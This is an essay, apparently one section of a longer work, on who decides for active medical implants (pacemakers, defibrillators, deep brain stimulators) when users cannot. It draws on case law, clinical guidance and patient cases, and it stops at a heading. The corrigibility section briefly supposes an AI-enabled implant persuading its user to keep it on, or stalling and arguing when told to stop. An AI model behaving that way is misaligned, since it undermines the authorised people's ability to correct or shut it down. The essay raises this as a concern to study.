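# Who has authority over an implanted AI when its user cannot decide

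## Implants that act, and people who cannot decide

An active implant is a medical device that stays inside the body and acts there, for example by pacing the heart, stimulating a region of the brain, or turning brain signals into speech. Many of these devices work without commands and keep working when the user is unconscious, confused or dying. Someone still has to decide what the device should do then, and whether it should keep running at all. This is an old problem in clinical ethics. As manufacturers add software that adapts and learns, it begins to overlap with a newer problem about AI, which is whose orders a machine should follow when its user cannot give sound ones.

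Jeffrey Butler, a retired professor in Connecticut, lived his last five years with a pacemaker. His daughter Katy told the story in Psychotherapy Networker's *Unhappy Endings* (2011). A cardiologist first recommended the device for a slow but symptomless heartbeat while Butler was well, and Butler, advised by his family doctor, was extremely reluctant. In November 2001 he had a stroke. A year later he needed a hernia repaired, but the cardiologist would not clear him for surgery without a pacemaker, and Butler could no longer discuss the trade-off. His wife Valerie agreed to the pacemaker within minutes. Over the following years he began to lose his sight, became incontinent and developed dementia while the pacemaker kept his heart in rhythm. In 2007 Valerie asked the cardiologist to turn it off, which can be done without surgery by holding a wand over the chest. He refused, and later compared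 doing so to putting a pillow over Butler's head. Butler died of pneumonia in a hospice wing in 2008, with the pacemaker still working perfectly (KevinMD, 2010).

Nothing malfunctioned. Butler could no longer say what he wanted. His wife could say it for him but could not carry it out herself, and the man who was able to do so objected.

### Unable to speak, or unable to decide

A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone awake, clear-headed and almost wholly paralysed, a condition called locked-in syndrome. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain implants, puts its prevalence at about 1 in 339,000. The best-known patient, Jean-Dominique Bauby, wrote a book by blinking one eyelid. He could still make decisions, and a better way to communicate them would have solved his problem. Butler, near the end of his life, could walk a little and roar at his caregivers, but he could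 not make a considered choice about the pacemaker, so no decoder could have communicated one.

From the outside, it is easy to confuse being unable to discuss a decision with being unable to weigh it. Katy Butler wrote that by late 2002 her father was too damaged to discuss the pacemaker "and perhaps even to weigh" it. The "perhaps" matters because he may still have been able to weigh it. That same autumn he had told her, in garbled speech, that his wife would have been better off if he had died. With time and help, he may also have been able to say something about a device whose battery would last ten years, but nobody seems to have tried to help him do so.

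English law sets a very low threshold for communicating a decision. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, which the government published alongside the statute, people with locked-in syndrome can probably still understand, retain and use information, and blinking "yes" or "no" is enough to count as communicating. But the law treats someone who cannot communicate at all as unable to decide, even if their reasoning is intact. An implant that lets such a person reliably answer "yes" for the first time therefore changes their legal standing without changing their reasoning. In Utah, the Utah Code's *75A-9-102. Capacity* (2025), in force since January 2026, allows a person to meet the communication requirement with "technological assistance".

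### How English law tests capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information for a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Under section 3 of England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who fails at any one of these four is unable to make the decision. Retaining the information for a short time is enough. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing. The consequences of not choosing matter more than usual with an implant, because the device keeps running if nobody chooses.

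The second condition is that the inability must come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Whoever alleges the inability must show it on the balance of probabilities. The test applies to one matter at one time. A woman might be able to say that she wants her stimulator turned down tonight but unable to weigh having it taken out. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that these abilities come in degrees, but the law reduces them to a yes or a no for each decision.

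Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that people have capacity, requires others to take all practicable steps to help them decide before treating them as unable to, and protects unwise decisions. The Court of Appeal set out limits to the presumption in September 2026 in *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*. A lower court had held that a council could rely on the presumption and assess a man's care needs without testing his capacity. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a qualified professional must assess capacity where there is reason to doubt it. The case concerned social care, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) treats the reasoning as equally relevant to other professionals whose work depends on someone's capacity. An implant that always obeyed its user because adults are presumed to have capacity would rely on the presumption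 much as the council did.

The law on capacity is hardest to apply when capacity comes and goes. A 2023 case concerned PG, a woman of 34 with an intellectual disability and autism who could make some decisions about her care when calm but not when anxious. The judge, Lieven J, could declare that PG lacked capacity only during episodes, or take a long view and declare that she lacked it for those decisions generally. Lieven J took the long view, because otherwise care workers would have had to judge PG's capacity moment by moment, each having seen a different part of the episode. *Fluctuating capacity*, a commentary from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, adds that orders made in advance for a future loss of capacity really work only for an obvious one-off event, such as childbirth, or when the loss has clear external triggers.

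An implant can measure continuously, which those care workers could not. But it measures a heart rhythm or a brain signal, and neither shows whether the person can understand or weigh information. A generalised seizure is about as clear as a trigger can be, while mania that builds over a fortnight is less clear. *Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) describes two errors a professional can make. One is to honour a refusal from someone who lacked capacity and who then comes to serious harm or dies. The other is to override a valid refusal and so violate the person's rights. Anyone who designs a stop button for an implant has to choose how much of each error to accept.

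Some implants also affect capacity itself. Meier and D'Sa discuss deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which electrodes implanted deep in the brain deliver electrical pulses. They imagine Margaret, who has capacity for complex decisions only while her stimulator is on, because it prevents seizures that would stop her retaining and weighing information. In other patients stimulation impairs thinking, so Meier and D'Sa propose that when a patient with a stimulator fails the capacity test, doctors should try the opposite setting before concluding that she cannot decide. They also imagine Ruth, who turns down difficult cancer surgery with the device on, when her mood is low, and leans towards it with the device off. She passes the capacity test either way, so the test does not detect this problem. Both women are fictional, but the effects on mood and risk-taking behind Ruth's case have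 occurred in real patients.

### Who decides instead

When an American patient lacks capacity, a surrogate is entitled to make medical decisions for them. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for states to adopt, covers agents the patient appointed beforehand, default surrogates such as a spouse or adult child, and court-authorised guardians. According to its drafters, state statutes typically do not address patients who object to having a surrogate decide at all. The model law adds a procedure for such objections.

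A surrogate must decide by set standards, and the *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues) gives their order for cardiac devices. The surrogate first follows the patient's advance directive, meaning instructions or a choice of surrogate that the patient made while they had capacity, for use if they lost it. Where the instructions don't cover the decision, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided based on the patient's own values. The surrogate decides by best interests, meaning what would be good for the patient, only if those values are unknown. Under the American Medical Association's ethics guidance, substituted judgment draws on the patient's recorded preferences, views about how life should be lived, and attitudes to sickness and particular procedures.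 A best-interests decision rests on pain, likely benefit, resulting impairments and quality of life as the patient experiences it.

Butler's living will refused life support if he were comatose or dying, but it did not mention dementia or define a pacemaker as life support, so it did not settle the question. That leaves substituted judgment, which means deciding as he would have decided. His reluctance to get a pacemaker while he was competent is good evidence of that, but not conclusive, because he was healthy when he considered it. Valerie explained her request by what she would have wanted him to do for her, which is strictly the wrong test. Katy came closer when, at a bioethicist's suggestion, she imagined a fifteen-minute conversation with her father as he had been before the dementia. Both approaches led to the same answer here, but they won't always.

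Valerie was also worn out, and in her journal she asked about her own quality of life as well as his. When a surrogate's decision seems mainly to serve the surrogate, the American Medical Association advises doctors to consult an ethics committee, which is a better response than a flat no. Lampert and colleagues state that a surrogate has the same right as the patient to have a device's therapy withdrawn, and that a clinician who objects on grounds of conscience may decline but must involve a willing colleague. Their statement, which appeared in 2010, two years too late for the Butlers, is professional consensus, not a court ruling. They acknowledge that the US Supreme Court has never ruled specifically on switching off a pacemaker or defibrillator, and they reason from its decisions on other life-sustaining treatment.

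English law uses "best interests" more broadly. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it governs every decision that others make for a person without capacity, and it includes much of what Americans put under substituted judgment: past and present wishes, written statements, beliefs and values. The decision-maker must also consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. That question is often the most useful one when someone can turn a device down today and up again next week.

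### How an implant chooses an action

How much a patient can settle in advance depends on what determines the implant's actions. The simplest implants deliver a constant output. A conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS) system, for example, sends the same pulses day and night until somebody reprograms it. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) follows a fixed rule. It monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers pacing or a shock when the rhythm meets set criteria. Before surgery, a patient can get a nearly complete answer about what either device will do.

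A closed-loop device measures a body signal and adjusts its own output in response, without a human command. The main example in the brain is adaptive DBS, which raises and lowers stimulation within limits that a clinician has set. The patient can know those limits but not what the device will be doing at a given time. Learning systems also revise the rule that links the signal to the output. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that such a controller could drift slowly and silently away from the behaviour its makers validated. The essay proposes a pre-approved range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, clinical review whenever the controller leaves that range, and stored versions of the controller so that clinicians can restore an earlier one.

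Speech implants with language models belong in their own category. A neural network estimates which speech sounds the user is attempting, and the language model assembles them into a likely sentence. The result is an utterance in the user's name, which could conceivably include "stop" or "I consent".

Consent gets weaker along this range. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano describe a patient who is doing well eighteen months after surgery. The manufacturer has updated the algorithm twice in that time, and the version now running is not the one on the consent form. Tavallaii and colleagues want consent forms to treat the device and its algorithm separately, which most do not.

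### Six powers over one device

Control over an implant consists of at least six separate powers, so there is no single answer to who holds it. Arrangements vary by device, but they usually follow roughly this pattern.

| Power | What it covers | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Which symptom or danger the device is there to treat | Patient and clinician together, before surgery, within the uses a regulator allows |
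| Set the limits | Range of output, thresholds for acting | The clinician who programs it, inside bounds the manufacturer builds in |
| Trigger | Starting a particular action | The device itself in an ICD or adaptive stimulator; the user in a speech implant |
| Stop | Pausing a function or switching it off | Patient or surrogate may require it; a clinician or technician normally carries it out |
| Alter the software | Changing the algorithm after surgery | The manufacturer, subject to regulation |
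| Remove | Taking the hardware out | Patient or surrogate consents; a surgeon operates |

The row for stopping doesn't show that the right to stop a device and the means of doing so can belong to different people, as the Butlers found. Valerie had the right as her husband's health-care proxy, but the cardiologist had the wand needed to do it. A power can also end up with nobody. Tavallaii and colleagues recall that recipients of the Argus II retinal implant lost support for devices still in their bodies after the programme ended, and that the collapse of Nuvectra in 2019 left people with spinal cord stimulators in a similar position.

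Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient can lose one of these powers and keep another. Someone in the middle stages of dementia may not understand a software update but still be able to say that a stimulation setting hurts. A rule that transfers all six powers to a surrogate at diagnosis takes away more than English law or American practice would allow.

### Corrigibility, and how far the cases carry

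An AI system is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down and does not resist or steer them. This definition does not specify who those people are.

Medicine has spent decades working out who should decide for patients who cannot. People usually assume that a corrigible machine has a competent operator who can switch it off, but the patients in these cases cannot fill that role, whether for an hour or permanently. AI theorists have a formal model of a related problem, in which a machine must decide whether to obey a stop command from someone whose judgement is impaired.

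The clinical cases are still analogies, because today's implants do narrow jobs. Even the controllers in adaptive stimulators are small programs, since an implant has little battery power and must respond in milliseconds. Butler's pacemaker could not argue with his wife or block the wand, and all the resistance came from a human being. We can therefore learn a good deal from cases like his about who should be able to stop a device, but almost nothing about whether a more capable system would let them. These cases also don't show how such a system might influence its user. An implant that could hold a conversation could explain a decision in simpler words, which is the sort of help the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires before anyone takes the decision away from the user, but it could also choose words that persuaded the user to keep it switched on.

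## Defibrillators that shock dying patients

A pacemaker like Jeffrey Butler's works without the patient noticing. Most implantable defibrillators (ICDs) can also pace a slow heart, but they are mainly used to stop a dangerously fast one. In ventricular tachycardia, the heart's lower chambers beat too fast. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood, which kills within minutes. A burst of rapid pacing ends some episodes of tachycardia, but the rest, and all fibrillation, need an electric shock, which a conscious patient feels. Some patients receive an ICD after surviving one of these rhythms (secondary prevention), and others because they are at high risk of a first one (primary prevention). Most ICD patients eventually die of something other than a dangerous rhythm, such as a failing heart or cancer, with the device still in place.

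### How an ICD detects a dangerous rhythm

Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, describe the rule that their employer builds into its devices. An electrode in the heart picks up each beat, and the device measures the time since the previous one. A clinician sets one or more rate zones, for example one starting at 160 beats a minute and another at 200. The software classes each interval as fast or slow, and when eight of the last ten are fast, a timer starts. The timer resets if fewer than six of the last ten are fast. If it runs out while the heart is still beating in that zone, the device delivers a burst of pacing or charges for a shock.

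Healthy hearts also beat fast during exercise, so clinicians can turn on further checks. The software can test whether the rate climbed gradually, as it would in exercise, and whether the beats are irregular, which suggests a disturbance in the upper chambers that the device should not shock. It can also compare the shape of the electrical signal with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. But the design favours treatment. Once the rhythm has been fast for long enough, the device delivers therapy unless one of these checks blocks it, and a second timer can override the block if the fast rate persists.

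Erring toward shocks makes sense for someone who wants to live, because missing a fibrillation is far worse than giving an unnecessary shock. But it means that some shocks are pointless. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose device detected twelve fast beats and began to charge. The fast rhythm stopped by itself during charging, and the device shocked him anyway, even though neither the device nor its lead was faulty.

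Clinicians can change how readily an ICD delivers treatment. MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial funded by Boston Scientific, compared conventional settings with two more cautious programs. The conventional settings treated rhythms from 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. One cautious program treated only rhythms of 200 or more, and the other waited a minute at 170 before treating. According to Zanker and colleagues, both reduced inappropriate treatment, and the higher threshold may also have reduced deaths.

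None of these settings depends on whether the patient is dying. The rule uses the timing and shape of heartbeats, and a failing body can produce the rhythm that triggers a shock. The shock may restore a workable rhythm for a few minutes before the underlying failure brings the fast one back. The device then fires again, so repeated shocks do not necessarily mean that it is faulty. Lampert and colleagues begin their 2010 statement with a relative's account of a man whose ICD went off twelve times in one night. The clinic adjusted it and sent him home, but the shocks started again the next day. Foley, in *Toward a Less Painful Death*, retells a nurse practitioner's report of a man in home hospice care who received 33 shocks as he lay dying in his wife's arms.

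### How often it happens

*The incidence and impact of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks* (Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 15 studies, 13 of which counted shocks near death. The share of patients who received at least one shock ranged from 3% to 68%.

| How the patients died | Last month | Last 24 hours | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, of a cardiac cause (7 studies) | no figure | 41% and 68% | 22% to 66% |
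| Not suddenly, of a cardiac cause (2 studies) | no figure | 24% and 33% | 7% and 14% |
| Of a non-cardiac cause (2 studies) | no figure | 20% | 3% and 8% |
| All deaths together (6 studies) | 17% to 32% | 3% to 32% | 8% and 31% |

Much of this spread comes from comparing different kinds of death. People who die suddenly with an ICD often die of the rhythms it treats, so many of them receive shocks. The samples are also small, and three of the seven studies of sudden death had only four or five patients each. Many of the studies date from the 1990s, when most recipients had already survived a dangerous rhythm and were more likely to have another. Since then, manufacturers and clinicians have moved to slower detection and more use of pacing, which should have lowered the rates.

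The way researchers counted shocks probably matters too. Gerstenfeld explains in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* that Sweden requires every ICD to be removed after death, so researchers there could analyse the devices themselves. They found shocks in the last hour of life in 31% of patients, though 82% of those in the study had ICDs for secondary prevention. An American team that surveyed 100 next of kin found that 8% of patients were shocked in their last minutes.

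The figures most relevant to palliative care are those for people who did not die suddenly. The 24% and 33% come from 106 patients from the 1990s. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life*, a later article by the same Rotterdam group, cites a recent Dutch study in which 9% of patients were shocked in their last month. That study included patients whose ICD was already off, so the risk with an active device is higher. Nobody has good numbers, but one in ten looks like a better guess for today than one in three.

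The evidence on whether these shocks cause suffering is mostly second-hand. In one survey that Stoevelaar and colleagues reviewed, 76% of physicians agreed that shocks at the end of life distress patients and their loved ones. In another, hospice administrators reported distress in 74% of the patients who received shocks and 92% of the families. Some dying patients are unconscious and may feel little, but one relative described shocks every twenty minutes that seemed to wake the patient from a bad dream, after which the patient lost consciousness again.

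### Turning off the shocks and keeping the pacing

A patient can keep a defibrillator's pacing without accepting its shocks. Clinicians can program the two functions separately, according to Resuscitation Council UK's *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020), a guide written with the British Cardiovascular Society and the National Council for Palliative Care. A cardiac physiologist, the technician who looks after these devices, turns off the shock function with an external programmer. This is painless and doesn't stop the heart, and the physiologist can turn the function back on if the patient recovers or has second thoughts. While it is off, the device won't treat a lethal heart rhythm.

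Patients have several options between full treatment and none. Lampert and colleagues describe turning off the shocks while leaving the bursts of rapid pacing active, which may suit someone who still wants some protection. A patient can also leave everything on and decline a new generator when the battery runs down.

In an emergency, a nurse or doctor can tape a ring magnet to the skin over the ICD to suspend detection and shocks without stopping pacing. Biotronik devices resume detection and shocks after eight hours under a magnet, so staff have to lift it for a few seconds and replace it every seven hours. The Resuscitation Council wants magnets in emergency and cardiac departments and ideally in hospices. Lampert and colleagues also suggest that clinicians consider giving a magnet, with instructions, to patients who have a terminal diagnosis.

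Giving the family a magnet would move control into the patient's home. Valerie Butler depended on a cardiologist, whereas a family with a magnet can stop a series of shocks at three in the morning without waiting for a technician. But a magnet works for anyone who holds it, including a frightened relative who stops a shock that the patient wanted.

A do-not-resuscitate order does not cover the ICD, though people often assume it does. A patient may reasonably refuse chest compressions but want the defibrillator left on, or want the shocks turned off but still accept resuscitation. *Turning Off an Implanted Life-Saving Device, Commentary 2* (Bramstedt, 2007) discusses a fictional patient, Mr Stone, who reassures his cardiologist before surgery for a mechanical heart pump that his do-not-resuscitate order still stands. Neither man considers that the pump will itself be continuous life support.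 Weeks later, Mr Stone depends on the pump and a ventilator, and he has to ask for the pump to be turned off.

### Is switching it off a kind of killing?

Lampert and colleagues, writing for the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart rhythm specialists, hold that a patient with the capacity to decide, or the surrogate of a patient without it, may have any treatment withdrawn, whether or not the patient is terminally ill and even if death follows. They see no ethical or legal difference between refusing an ICD at the start and having it switched off years later. They consider it battery for a clinician to continue a refused treatment, whatever the motive. They also argue that deactivation is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia, because the clinician neither intends nor causes the death.

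The argument from intention works well for the shock function. If a man lives for three more months after his doctor turns it off, turning it off has still achieved its aim, which was to spare him the shocks.

This reasoning works less well for a pacemaker in someone whose heart will not beat without one. Lampert and colleagues accept that the direct burdens of pacing are minimal. They count indirect burdens, such as a prolonged and painful death, lost dignity and expense. But a patient can avoid a prolonged death only by dying sooner, so it is hard to maintain that death is not part of the aim. They can reply that the clinician intends only to respect a refusal, as when withdrawing a ventilator. That seems right, but then the refusal justifies the act, and the clinician's state of mind matters much less.

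The cause of death also doesn't distinguish withdrawing treatment from killing. Lampert and colleagues quote Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote for the US Supreme Court that a patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment "dies from an underlying fatal disease or pathology". If an heir secretly tapes a magnet over a healthy man's ICD and the man's heart then fibrillates, he too dies of heart disease, but everyone would still call it killing. The physical act and the disease can be the same in both cases, but only in the first did the patient, or someone entitled to speak for the patient, agree to the act. Resuscitation Council UK includes this condition when it describes withdrawal as lawful provided that it follows a competent refusal or is in the patient's best interests.

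A device that checked who was giving the order could stop the heir. It might also stop a hospice nurse whose name was not in its records, so it would need an emergency override, which the heir could also try to use.

Many people nevertheless feel that pacemakers are different. Lampert and colleagues report a survey in which about 10% of clinicians who care for patients with cardiac devices regarded switching off a pacemaker in a patient who depends on it as assisted suicide or euthanasia. Some European countries prohibited this when the paper was written.

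The philosophical version of this objection distinguishes regulative treatments, which help the body return to its own balance, from constitutive treatments, which take over a function the body has lost. An ICD shock is regulative, while a pacemaker in complete heart block is constitutive. Lampert and colleagues answer that doctors withdraw ventilators and feeding tubes, which are also constitutive.

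A more refined objection further divides constitutive treatments into substitutes and replacements. Dialysis only substitutes for the kidneys, but a transplanted kidney replaces them and becomes part of the patient, so removing it would look like killing. On this account, a replacement works as the healthy organ did, responds to changes in the body, and needs no outside energy source or expert control. Lampert and colleagues class pacemakers as substitutes, like dialysis, because pacemakers lack these features.

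This reply may become less convincing as implants improve. Many pacemakers already raise the heart rate during exertion, and engineers are trying to make implants more responsive and less dependent on clinicians. By these criteria, the case for letting anyone switch off an implant would weaken as the implant became better and more independent, which would be odd for a pacemaker and worrying for a capable AI system.

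Lampert and colleagues also make an argument that avoids this problem. They compare a pacemaker with a pig's heart valve, which has every feature of a replacement. To remove the valve, a surgeon has to open the chest and inflict a new injury, whereas switching off a pacemaker does not injure the patient. The comparison depends on what stopping the device does to the patient, however sophisticated the device is.

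*The ethical and legal implications of deactivating an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* instead proposes treating ICDs as "integral devices", an intermediate category with special rules. The category reflects how people feel about something inside their own chest, but that feeling is no obvious reason to give a competent patient less say over it.

There is a more practical reason to leave pacing on. The Catholic Health Association's *bibliography implantable cardiac devices at life's end* notes that most people with pacemakers do not depend on them completely. Turning one off may therefore cause a slow heartbeat and gradual organ failure instead of a quick death. An ICD patient who wants only to avoid shocks can avoid that risk by keeping the pacing on.

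### Clinicians who refuse, and patients who meet resistance

Lampert and colleagues say that clinicians who object to deactivation on grounds of conscience may decline but must find a willing colleague. The same rule covers manufacturers' employees, who according to one survey carried out about half of all deactivations. Clinicians should explain their objection without distressing the patient, and the hospital administration or ethics committee should help if a willing colleague is hard to find. British guidance similarly requires healthcare professionals to follow a competent patient's request even if they think it unwise, and if one of them is unwilling, another must do it.

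Some objectors will dislike even a duty to refer, because a doctor who believes that deactivation is killing may feel that finding someone else to do it is taking part. But without that duty, one person's conscience could decide the matter for the patient, as it did for the Butlers. Lampert and colleagues base the right to decline on clinicians being moral agents with their own beliefs. That reasoning does not extend to software, so the exemption would not cover an implant that stalled or argued when an authorised person told it to stop.

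A competent patient can meet resistance too. In *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, Pullman and Hodgkinson describe a man who wanted his ICD taken out. It had saved his life at least twice, and his clinicians warned that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. Assessors judged him competent, but the ethics consultation service, which included Pullman and Hodgkinson, spent more than eight months consulting, arguing with him and cajoling him, without changing his mind.

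Strictly, he was not entitled to have the device surgically removed. Lampert and colleagues advise against removal when reprogramming has the same effect, because taking out the leads can cause infection or injury, and a doctor has no duty to operate. But he was entitled to have the device switched off, which takes a few minutes with a programmer, so eight months of persuasion is hard to justify.

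Lantos argues in *Reason, Emotion, and Implanted Devices* that the clinicians' discomfort was a sound warning and that the bioethical principles led everyone astray. The man later had cardiac events that the ICD could have prevented, and he came to regret his choice. Lantos is right that unease can be informative, and it was reasonable to slow down for someone who was not dying. But the man's regret shows only that the decision turned out badly for him, not that someone else had the authority to make it.

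In Lantos's account, the man did not accept that turning off the ICD would raise his risk of death, which seems more important than the emotions. For Lampert and colleagues, capacity includes appreciating one's situation and the consequences of a choice. If he could not take in the risk, his capacity for this decision was in doubt, but if he understood the prediction and thought his doctors were wrong, he was entitled to act on his own view. His assessors evidently concluded that he understood and disagreed, and after that the efforts to persuade him should probably have been much shorter.

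Doctors can resist deactivation more bluntly. Standing, Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *'You can't start a car when there's no petrol left'*, observed 38 consultations in English hospitals and interviewed 80 patients, relatives and clinicians. One patient, called Fred in the paper, had turned down a heart transplant and wanted his ICD switched off. He recalled his cardiologist telling him "you'll basically drop down dead as soon as I switch it off". This was false, as Fred found out when the device was eventually switched off. The researchers heard only Fred's account, but a patient who believed this warning would have kept a device he did not want.

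### What happens when nobody decides

Most patients never reach a dispute over switching off the device's shocks. The best long-term figures come from Leiden in the Netherlands. In *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 1,606 people who had received an ICD at one university hospital and died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had switched off the shock function before death in 42% of them. The yearly rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but almost all of the increase came before 2015, after which the trend was flat.

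The 42% understates how well the hospital did, because it includes deaths that nobody could have planned for. Without the 162 sudden deaths and the 157 from unknown causes, the share is almost exactly half. But a third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life, and only about a quarter more than a month before death.

Al Jaff and colleagues cannot say what caused the rise, because their study was retrospective, although the rate jumped after European guidance in 2010 and again after Dutch guidance in 2013. They also cannot say how many patients received shocks, since the hospital does not routinely read devices after death. Deactivation may be less common elsewhere, because the Netherlands is small and technicians can reach a patient's home quickly. In Leiden, 45% of those who died of heart failure had the shocks turned off. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator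 in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) reports that 12 out of 51 patients, or 24%, had them turned off at a hospital in Tokyo.

Heart failure makes it difficult to judge when to deactivate an ICD. Cancer often follows a fairly predictable course towards the end, and in Leiden 59% of ICD patients who died of it had the device deactivated. People with heart failure get worse, go into hospital, recover and go home, sometimes many times, and any of those admissions could be the last.

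It is also unclear who is responsible for raising the subject. Standing and colleagues found that no group of clinicians took primary responsibility. Cardiologists rarely saw patients after the operation, and some of the physiologists, who saw them regularly, felt untrained for a conversation about death. One patient had told a heart failure nurse in advance that he wanted his ICD turned off. When he was dying, the cardiologist questioned the decision and asked the patient's wife whether she thought he was ready. She said no, but the nurse intervened and the shocks were turned off hours before he died.

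Patients may not know that they can choose to have their defibrillator turned off. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* (Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues, 2019) reports on focus groups in which 41 Dutch patients discussed deactivation. Some had never heard that it was possible, and one man had thought that he could not die with a defibrillator in his chest.

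In all these situations, the device keeps doing what a doctor programmed it to do at the start, which was to prevent sudden death in someone who wanted to go on living. It continues after the person has stopped wanting this, because it stays on unless someone decides to turn it off. Most medical treatment needs a new decision to continue. A course of drugs ends unless someone renews it, and a surgeon must ask before operating again. An ICD needs no renewal until its battery runs down, which takes years.

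Reversing the default would not solve this. About one in six patients who go into hospital with heart failure die within 30 days, according to research that al Jaff and colleagues cite. An ICD that turned itself off at the first admission would therefore leave the other five without protection. A more capable implant with access to medical records might estimate much better when its user was dying, but that estimate would not show what the user wanted, and two users with the same prognosis could need opposite settings. In one of the Dutch focus groups, a man who feared shocks more than death wanted his ICD off as soon as he became seriously ill, while another expected to welcome a shock even if he was about to die.

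A better use for such an estimate would be to prompt a conversation. People interviewed by Standing and colleagues suggested asking again after a shock, at a hospital or hospice admission, or when a patient completes a do-not-resuscitate form. Replacing the generator is another obvious moment to ask, because keeping the ICD then takes a deliberate act and an operation. Yet 173 of the Leiden patients, or 11%, had a replacement in their last year of life. In *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, the European Heart Rhythm Association and other societies put the median rate of major complications from replacement at 4%. They recommend mentioning before the first implant, where appropriate, that a patient can later decline a new generator. Al Jaff and colleagues suggest returning to the question about a year before the replacement is due.

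## A brain stimulator that relieved Parkinson's disease and caused mania

Changing the settings of a deep brain stimulator can change the patient's judgement, including their judgement about the settings, whereas switching off a defibrillator's shocks does not. In the early 2000s, a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease had to choose between living in one of two conditions, and he was capable of making that choice in only one of them.

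### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens movement, and often causes tremor. When drugs no longer control it, surgeons can place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. This structure is connected to circuits for movement, mood and motivation, so stimulating it can affect all three.

Albert Leentjens, a psychiatrist in Maastricht, and three colleagues described the man's case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). He was 62 and had been receiving stimulation for three years. Parkinson's had confined him to bed, and the stimulator restored good mobility, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward against his will, according to Horstkötter and de Wert's *Ethical Considerations* (2020),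 and his doctors considered him incapable of making decisions.

When they changed the stimulation, the mania stopped and his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden again. No setting in between worked. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that as the disease progressed, the range of settings strong enough to help him move but too weak to make him disinhibited had gradually shrunk to nothing.

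He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed and bedridden, or in a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, and he chose the ward, so they had him legally committed to the regional psychiatric hospital. Horstkötter and de Wert add that his doctors arranged to turn the stimulation off from time to time so that he could regain his capacity and review the choice.

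### Whether his doctors should have agreed

No medical fact made one of these lives better than the other. Horstkötter and de Wert argue that in such cases the patient must judge which harm is lesser and the doctors must respect the answer. The man had also experienced both conditions. If his doctors had refused, they would have kept a competent man in bed to protect a competence he valued less than being able to move.

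Losing capacity is not in itself a reason to refuse a treatment, since everyone who has a general anaesthetic loses it temporarily, but this man was giving it up indefinitely. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon, who sees a paradox in the case. By autonomously accepting the treatment, the man would lose the capacity to decide later whether to continue it or to have any other treatment.

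The periodic reviews largely answer Glannon's objection, because they let the man decide again at intervals. Without them, a single choice would have governed the rest of his life, and the case for honouring it would have been much weaker. The protection was still fragile, because a manic patient is unlikely to ask for a review and the protection therefore depended on the clinicians continuing to offer one.

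He may also have chosen under too much pressure from his symptoms. *Informed consent and decision-making capacity in neuromodulation* (Berghmans, 2008) lists desperation and hopelessness among the factors that can undermine a well-considered decision, and a man who cannot leave his bed has reason to feel both. But he also knew from his distress what one of the two options would be like. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) argues that if doctors excluded depressed patients for being desperate, those most in need of a last-resort treatment would be the least likely to get it.

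Some ethicists would set a stricter test of capacity because so much was at stake. Berghmans describes the main objection to this sliding scale: the same person could count as capable of accepting a treatment but incapable of refusing it. The objection hardly applies to the Dutch case, because both answers involved a grave loss and the man would have faced the same strict test whichever he gave.

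His behaviour had already caused serious trouble for his family, and Horstkötter and de Wert describe him as a danger to himself and others when manic. This was a good reason not to send him home with the stimulator on, but he had not asked for that and had accepted confinement as part of the choice. If he had demanded to leave once he was manic again, his doctors would have faced the problem of self-binding directives, in which people ask in advance for their later refusal to be overridden.

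On balance, his doctors seem to have been right to do as he asked, mainly because they planned to keep checking whether he still wanted it. But they could only ask him while the stimulation was off and he was stuck in bed, so they never consulted him in the state in which he had to live on the ward.

### Whose wishes count as authentic

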